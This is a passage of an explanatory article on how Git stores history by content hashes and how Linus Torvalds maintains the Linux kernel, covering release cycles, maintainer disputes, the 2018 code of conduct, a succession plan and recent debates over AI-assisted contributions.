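Torvalds designed Git much as he would have designed a file system. It keeps a database of objects and names each one by its hash, a number computed from the object's content. Git's original hash function, SHA-1, turns content of any length into a number of 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The same content always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one.

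Suppose a file contains the word "hello" and a newline character, six bytes in all. Git puts a header in front, consisting of the word "blob", a space, the number 6 and a zero byte, then computes the SHA-1 hash of the header and text together, which begins ce013625. *Chapter 8. Secrets Revealed*, from a guide to Git, works through the same steps for "sweet", which has the same length and therefore the same header, but a hash that begins aa823728. The hash does not depend on the file's name, so Git needs to store identical files only once.

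A project's history consists mainly of three kinds of objects:

- A blob holds the content of one file.
- A tree is a directory listing. It gives the name and permissions of each file, along with the hash of its blob, and it can also list other trees as subdirectories.
- A commit records the state of the whole project at one moment. It contains the hash of the top tree, the hashes of the commits that came directly before it (its parents), the author, the date and a message explaining the change.

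If a programmer changes "hello" to "jello", Git creates a new blob with a new name. The tree that lists the file includes that name, so it gets a new name too, as does every tree above it. The new commit contains the hash of the new top tree and points to the previous commit as its parent. The old objects don't change, so Git can recreate the earlier version from the old commit.

Most earlier systems saved space by storing only the differences between versions of a file. Git at first stored a complete, compressed copy of every version because this was simple and fast. In the trial with Morton's patches, 859 kilobytes of email added about 9 megabytes to the database. Morton estimated that the kernel's history would grow by 2 gigabytes a year, which Torvalds called "peanuts". Later versions of Git pack similar objects together and store their differences, which saves most of that space.

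The parent links let Git start a branch, a separate line of development for trying out a new feature, for example, with little time or storage. A branch is only a label that refers to one commit, so starting one copies none of the project's files. To merge two branches, Git follows their parent links back to a commit they share and works out what each side has changed since then. It combines these changes and records a commit with two parents. A person has to step in only where the changes conflict, typically because both sides edited the same lines. Git can also skip any directory whose hash is the same on both sides, since its contents must be identical.

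Developers had usually treated a merge as a major event to plan for. Torvalds told the Linux Foundation that he commonly did tens of merges a day in busy periods and that Git's part took a couple of seconds. Because every full copy contains the whole history, programmers can work without a network connection, and each copy serves as a backup. Torvalds particularly valued that Git ended arguments over who may write to a central server. Anyone can record changes in their own copy, and other people decide whether to pull them.

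### What the hashes protect

Git names each stored file by a hash of its content, so if a disk fault alters the file, Git can detect the error by computing the hash again. Torvalds had seen data corruption with BitKeeper, which used checksums for only some of its data. The hashes also make it hard to rewrite history secretly. Changing a file in an old version would change the hash of that commit and every later one, so the result would no longer match other people's copies.

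Git's hashes protect against deliberate tampering only if nobody can construct two different contents with the same hash. In April 2005 some developers worried that someone could. MIT Technology Review reports that Torvalds answered one question about security by comparing it to asking "what if a meteorite hit my plane while it was in flight?" In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. In response, Git's developers adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects the attack and began preparing a move to SHA-256, a stronger function with longer hashes.

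Git has been able to create SHA-256 repositories since 2020. The developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new projects in version 3.0, which they expected to release by the end of 2026. On 10 November 2026 the latest stable release was 2.56.1, which uses SHA-1 by default. Existing projects do not switch automatically, and converting one changes the name of every commit.

Torvalds told GitHub that the work on SHA-256 was "mostly pointless", because he had chosen SHA-1 to detect corruption and never for security. That explains his original choice but is a weaker argument against replacing SHA-1 now. Developers often digitally sign releases to prove where they came from. The signature covers the hash of a commit, not the files themselves, so it is only as reliable as the hash function.

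### From a rough tool to the usual one

To record a change, early users of Git had to run one command to store the file, another to create the tree and a third to create the commit, and keep track of the 40-digit names these commands printed. Torvalds regarded the commands as plumbing on which other people could build something more convenient. Within days Petr Baudis had written a set of scripts for this purpose.

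Torvalds maintained Git for less than four months. He chose Hamano as his successor because Hamano had been contributing since about the first week and had good taste, which Torvalds judged from Hamano's patches and reactions to other people's code. Hamano still maintained Git when he announced version 2.56.1. Under him, contributors combined separate steps into simpler commands, added `git status` to show what had changed, and rewrote many slow scripts in C.

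Complaints about Git's difficulty continued for years. Morton said that Git was "expressly designed to make you feel less intelligent than you thought you were". Some of the difficulty was deliberate, since Torvalds disliked CVS so much that he sometimes chose different command names. He told the Linux Foundation in 2015 that Git had deserved its reputation for being difficult mainly in its first six months to a year, and that people who had never used CVS found it easier. But when McVoy released BitKeeper as open source in 2016, Willis noted that Git's complexity was still a common criticism. In 2019 Git's developers added two simpler commands, `git switch` and `git restore`, for jobs that the confusing `git checkout` had previously handled.

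According to Torvalds, opinion turned in Git's favor between 2007 and 2010, when web developers using the Ruby on Rails framework adopted it. Many of them were young and had never used another version control system. Hosting services such as GitHub also made it easy to publish a project. In Stack Overflow's surveys of software developers, the share using Git rose from 69% in 2015 to 94% in 2022. Torvalds gave GitHub a more recent figure of about 98%, though he did not know how accurate it was. He thinks Git's popularity now sustains itself because programmers do not want to learn a second system for a new project.

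In the same interview he gave the credit to Hamano and the other contributors, and said he was not sure that Git had fundamentally changed software development. Git did what he needed within its first year, and he then lost interest in it. His daughter told him that people in her college's computer science lab knew him better for Git than for Linux.

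## His work as maintainer of the Linux kernel

Torvalds stopped maintaining Git after a few months but continued to maintain the kernel. Every official version of Linux comes from his copy of the source code, which developers call the mainline. A change becomes part of Linux when he merges it into the mainline, normally after at least one other developer has checked it.

### From a patch to the mainline

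Developers usually submit kernel patches by email to a public list, where anyone can read and answer them. On 23 December 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin sent the Linux kernel mailing list a small patch, *docs* (2025), proposing a new documentation page for contributors who use AI coding tools. Authors often revise a patch after other developers comment on it, and Levin's message is marked as version 2.

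An email containing a patch begins with an explanation of the change. The affected lines of source code follow, with a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add. Reviewers quote the lines they object to and comment underneath. The kernel's source code includes a list of maintainers and a script that identifies which of them should receive a given patch.

The explanation ends with a line reading "Signed-off-by", followed by the author's name. The author uses this line to certify the right to submit the code under the kernel's license. Torvalds introduced the practice in 2004, during the SCO lawsuit, so that developers could trace how each change entered the kernel. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, accepted Levin's patch into his own repository and added his sign-off below Levin's.

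Patches that maintainers accept also go into linux-next, a trial version that combines work from all parts of the kernel. If two maintainers have changed the same code in incompatible ways, the conflict usually shows up there first. Corbet then asked Torvalds to pull a batch of documentation changes. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* dates the merge to 10 February 2026 and includes Corbet's summary of the batch, which Torvalds copied into the permanent record. Levin's page came out with version 7.0 on 12 April, 110 days after his email.

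### The release cycle

Torvalds could take Corbet's batch in February because the merge window was open. For two weeks after each release he accepts new features, then closes the window by publishing a test version called rc1, for release candidate. After that he wants only fixes. He publishes another candidate each week until he considers the kernel ready, usually after seven or eight. Corbet (2024) called nine weeks a typical cycle in *Some 6.9 development statistics*. Version 7.1, released on 14 June 2026, also took nine weeks, according to LWN's *Development statistics for the 7.1 kernel*.

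The kernel's current release schedule dates from 2005. Before that, features could wait years for a stable release (almost three years separated versions 2.4 and 2.6), so developers had good reason to push in unfinished work. Now a feature that misses one merge window can go into the next, about nine weeks later.

In early December 2026 the latest full release was 7.3, and 7.4 was still in testing. *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026) reported the fifth release candidate for 7.4 on 30 November. Torvalds was unhappy with its size, according to lacyc3's Hungarian translation of his announcement (*Megjelent a Linux 7.4-rc5*, 2026). Most of the changes were trivial driver fixes, and he thought many of them could have waited for the next merge window. He argued that even a simple fix carries some risk, so he would start sending back requests that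 did not fix something important.

Torvalds oversees a kernel that is taking in record numbers of changes. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, reports 20,260 commits for the 7.3 cycle, or more than 300 a day, the first total above 20,000. The merge window for 7.4 brought in 19,671, beating the previous record of 16,267. By 1 November the source code had reached 41.6 million lines, including comments and blank lines, almost 590,000 more than when 7.3 came out. Much of the increase came from files describing AMD graphics chips.

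The number of contributors has grown too. Corbet (2026) counted 2,362 developers for version 7.0, 489 of them new to the kernel. Two years earlier, 2,028 had worked on version 6.9, 285 of them for the first time.

After Torvalds releases a version, he moves on to the next merge window, while Greg Kroah-Hartman, Levin and others maintain the stable versions, copying later fixes back into them.

### Programs that worked must keep working

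Torvalds treats regressions, which are faults that break something that used to work, as more serious than other bugs. His best-known rule is that a new kernel must not break existing userspace programs, meaning those that run outside the kernel. In December 2012 a change to a video driver altered an error code and caused problems in PulseAudio, a program that handles sound. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, who maintained the video drivers, suggested that the bug was in PulseAudio. Torvalds told him to shut up, with an obscenity, and wrote "WE DO NOT BREAK USERSPACE!"

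Chehab may well have been right about PulseAudio, but the rule applies either way. Users can see only that their sound stopped working when they installed the new kernel. If this happened often, they would put off updates, including those that close security holes. The drawback of the rule is that the kernel may have to keep a badly designed feature for decades because some program depends on it.

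Torvalds applied the rule to correct code in September 2019. Developers had improved the ext4 file system so that it read the disk less often while a computer started. The kernel partly relied on the unpredictable timing of this disk activity to generate random numbers. With less activity, some computers could not gather enough randomness, and a program that needed random numbers during startup waited indefinitely, so the computer appeared to hang.

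Just before releasing version 5.3, Torvalds removed an improvement to the ext4 file system because it had exposed a fault in how the kernel supplied random numbers, which he had no time to fix safely. He told developers, "I reverted a commit that wasn't actually buggy." Within two weeks he had written code that let the kernel generate randomness actively instead of waiting for it, and he restored the improvement.

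The rule doesn't protect code inside the kernel. Developers may change how the kernel's parts call each other at any time, as long as they update everything in the mainline that depends on the old way. A company that keeps its driver outside the mainline has to update it itself, which is a strong reason to submit the driver to Linux.

### Why he writes little code

By 2019 Torvalds rarely wrote kernel code. "I'm not a programmer anymore," he told Dirk Hohndel, a friend and fellow developer, on stage in Lyon that October. He often sketched code in an email and left someone else to finish and test it. He described his job as saying no. Thousands of people could write a driver, but someone had to decide between maintainers who disagreed. With 300 changes to the kernel a day, that left little time for programming.

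He still makes exceptions for problems that interest him. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) describes eight patches from October 2026 for files that many threads, or parallel strands of a program, read at once. The kernel keeps recently read data in memory. Each thread raises a shared counter before reading the data, to keep the kernel from reusing that memory, and lowers it afterward. When many threads do this, they slow each other down.

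In the new version, readers skip the counter, and the kernel instead waits a short time before reusing freed memory. On Torvalds's laptop, eight threads went from about 10 million reads a second to at least 30 million, though he had switched off some security protections. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the patches under his direction.

### What he decides and what he cannot

Torvalds decides what enters the mainline, when a version is ready and what number it gets. He can also remove code. Kent Overstreet's file system bcachefs entered Linux with version 6.7 in January 2024. Overstreet repeatedly sent new features during the weeks reserved for fixes, arguing that people could lose data if they had to wait. Torvalds accepted one more batch in June 2025 but wrote that he expected to part ways with Overstreet, and later that year he removed bcachefs from the kernel. Overstreet went on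 developing it separately.

Torvalds cannot order other kernel developers to do anything, since most of them work for companies or in their spare time. He depends on well over a hundred maintainers to check code he has no time to read, and they expect a say over their own parts of the kernel.

Maintainers of parts of the kernel can reject changes to their own code, but Torvalds decides how far that authority extends. In February 2025 he settled a dispute involving Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices access memory directly. Hellwig had objected to a patch that would let drivers written in Rust use that code, because he feared that a second language would make the kernel impossible to maintain. Torvalds answered that Hellwig could keep Rust out of his own code and ignore the new patch, but could not control who used that code.

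Maintainers can also be cautious about using their power. In July 2026, Corbet hesitated to apply a few-line change to the documentation, though three developers had already approved it (Corbet, 2026, *coding-assistants*). The change affected a rule for all contributors, and he wrote, "I don't think it's my role to set this sort of policy." He asked several maintainers and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, whether they agreed.

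Anyone who dislikes Torvalds's decisions can use their rights under the GPL to develop a separate version, which programmers call forking. This is hard work, because the developers have to adapt their version to every new kernel, and most eventually try to get their changes into Torvalds's version, the mainline. A group led by Thomas Gleixner maintained patches outside the mainline for about 20 years to make Linux respond within guaranteed times, as industrial machines require. Torvalds merged the last major piece in September 2024.

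Torvalds and the maintainers have to follow the law. In October 2024 Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the list of maintainers. He cited only "various compliance requirements", and other developers asked which requirements he meant. James Bottomley, a longtime maintainer, later explained that the lawyers were concerned about US sanctions. People could not be listed as maintainers if their employer, or a company that owned it, was on the US sanctions list.

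Torvalds refused to reverse the removals. He blamed many of the complaints on "Russian trolls" and wrote that, as a Finn, he was not going to support Russian aggression. Developers had asked why no explanation was given when the project's disputes are normally argued in public, and his reply did not address this. Serge Semin, one of those removed, wrote a farewell message listing years of work on the kernel, much of it unpaid.

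### Abusive emails and the apology of 2018

The 2012 message to Chehab was one of many in which Torvalds insulted developers in public. In July 2013 Sage Sharp, who worked on the kernel's USB code at Intel, asked him to stop. Torvalds replied that he had no interest in acting professionally and would not "buy into the fake politeness", which he associated with office politics and backstabbing. He thought people should know exactly where they stood with him. At a conference in New Zealand in January 2015 he said he was not a nice person and cared about the technology, not about his listeners.

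A maintainer has to reject bad code clearly but can do so without insults, and people who expect abuse may never send their code. Sharp announced in October 2015 that they had left kernel development, saying they could not work in a community that respected their technical skill but not them as a person.

On 16 September 2018, in the announcement of a test version of Linux 4.19, Torvalds changed his position on his behavior. He had booked a family vacation for the same dates as the yearly meeting of leading maintainers, and in the resulting discussions, colleagues had confronted him about how he behaved. He called his attacks in emails "unprofessional and uncalled for", apologized, and said he would take time off to get help with understanding people's emotions. He also considered a filter to block his emails if they contained swear words. The *New Yorker*, which had been asking him about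 his conduct, published an article on it three days later.

The kernel project adopted a new code of conduct on the same day. It replaced the 2015 "Code of Conflict", which had mostly warned contributors to expect criticism and told them whom to contact if they felt abused. The new code was based on the Contributor Covenant, which many open source projects use. It listed unacceptable behavior, such as personal attacks, and provided for penalties. Some developers complained that Torvalds had accepted it without the public review that other patches receive. Kroah-Hartman ran the project during the break, released 4.19 on 22 October and handed the kernel back to Torvalds.

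The code of conduct has had some practical effect. In November 2024 the committee that handles complaints found that Overstreet had abused another developer, and with the advisory board's approval it restricted his participation in the 6.13 development cycle. Torvalds accepted none of his code for that version.

Torvalds's own emails have changed less consistently. In February 2025 he told Hector Martin, who led the work on Linux for Apple's computers, that the problem might be Martin himself. Martin resigned as a maintainer soon afterward. That August, Torvalds rejected a late batch of patches for RISC-V processors as "garbage". Most of his widely reported outbursts since 2018 have been about code or ideas, with fewer personal insults than before, but this impression is based on cases that made the news. The growing number of new contributors is not conclusive either, because hiring by companies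 and better tools could also explain it.

### A plan for replacing him

Someone else ran a release during Torvalds's break in 2018, but it was still unclear who would take over if Torvalds, now 56, could not return. Kernel developers discussed this at their Maintainers Summit in Tokyo in December 2025 and added a written plan to the documentation in January 2026.

The plan names no successor. If whoever runs the mainline can no longer do so and cannot arrange a handover, the organizer of the latest summit has 72 hours to start a discussion among the people invited to it. The chair of the advisory board is the substitute organizer. The invited maintainers and the board then meet as soon as possible to decide how to manage the mainline, and may choose one person or several to do it. Within two weeks, they must tell other developers what will happen next.

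The plan gives the decision to people who already know the work and each other. It contains no voting rule, so it would be harder to use if the maintainers were deeply divided. It is meant for emergencies, and Torvalds can still arrange his own retirement differently.

### AI in kernel work

In October 2024 Torvalds called the AI industry "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality", according to It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*, though he thought real uses might appear in five years. By January 2026 he was using Google's coding tool Antigravity for part of AudioNoise, a hobby project on digital guitar effects. The tool wrote a sound-display program in Python, a language he knew poorly.

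AI also led to a flood of kernel bug reports. In May 2026 Torvalds wrote that these reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". PC Gamer's *The continued flood of AI reports* explains that many people reported a bug and did nothing more. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now requires AI tools to try to reproduce a bug and write a fix. A person must review the patch, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it.

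Contributors no longer have to tag AI-assisted patches. Only about 10% of changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, and maintainers agreed in October to drop it, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

In July Torvalds joined a dispute about Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews patches. The developer Laurent Pinchart wanted maintainers to check its comments first, so that patch authors would not have to sort out false alarms. Roman Gushchin, who helped create Sashiko, replied that this would defeat its purpose of reducing maintainers' work. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Torvalds wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that people who objected could fork it or walk away.

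In October Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds attacked "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'", as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure, not a ban. LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) warns that without tags, developers will struggle to trace faults to AI-written code. It also argues that the GPL may become unenforceable in the United States, where copyright does not cover AI-generated text.
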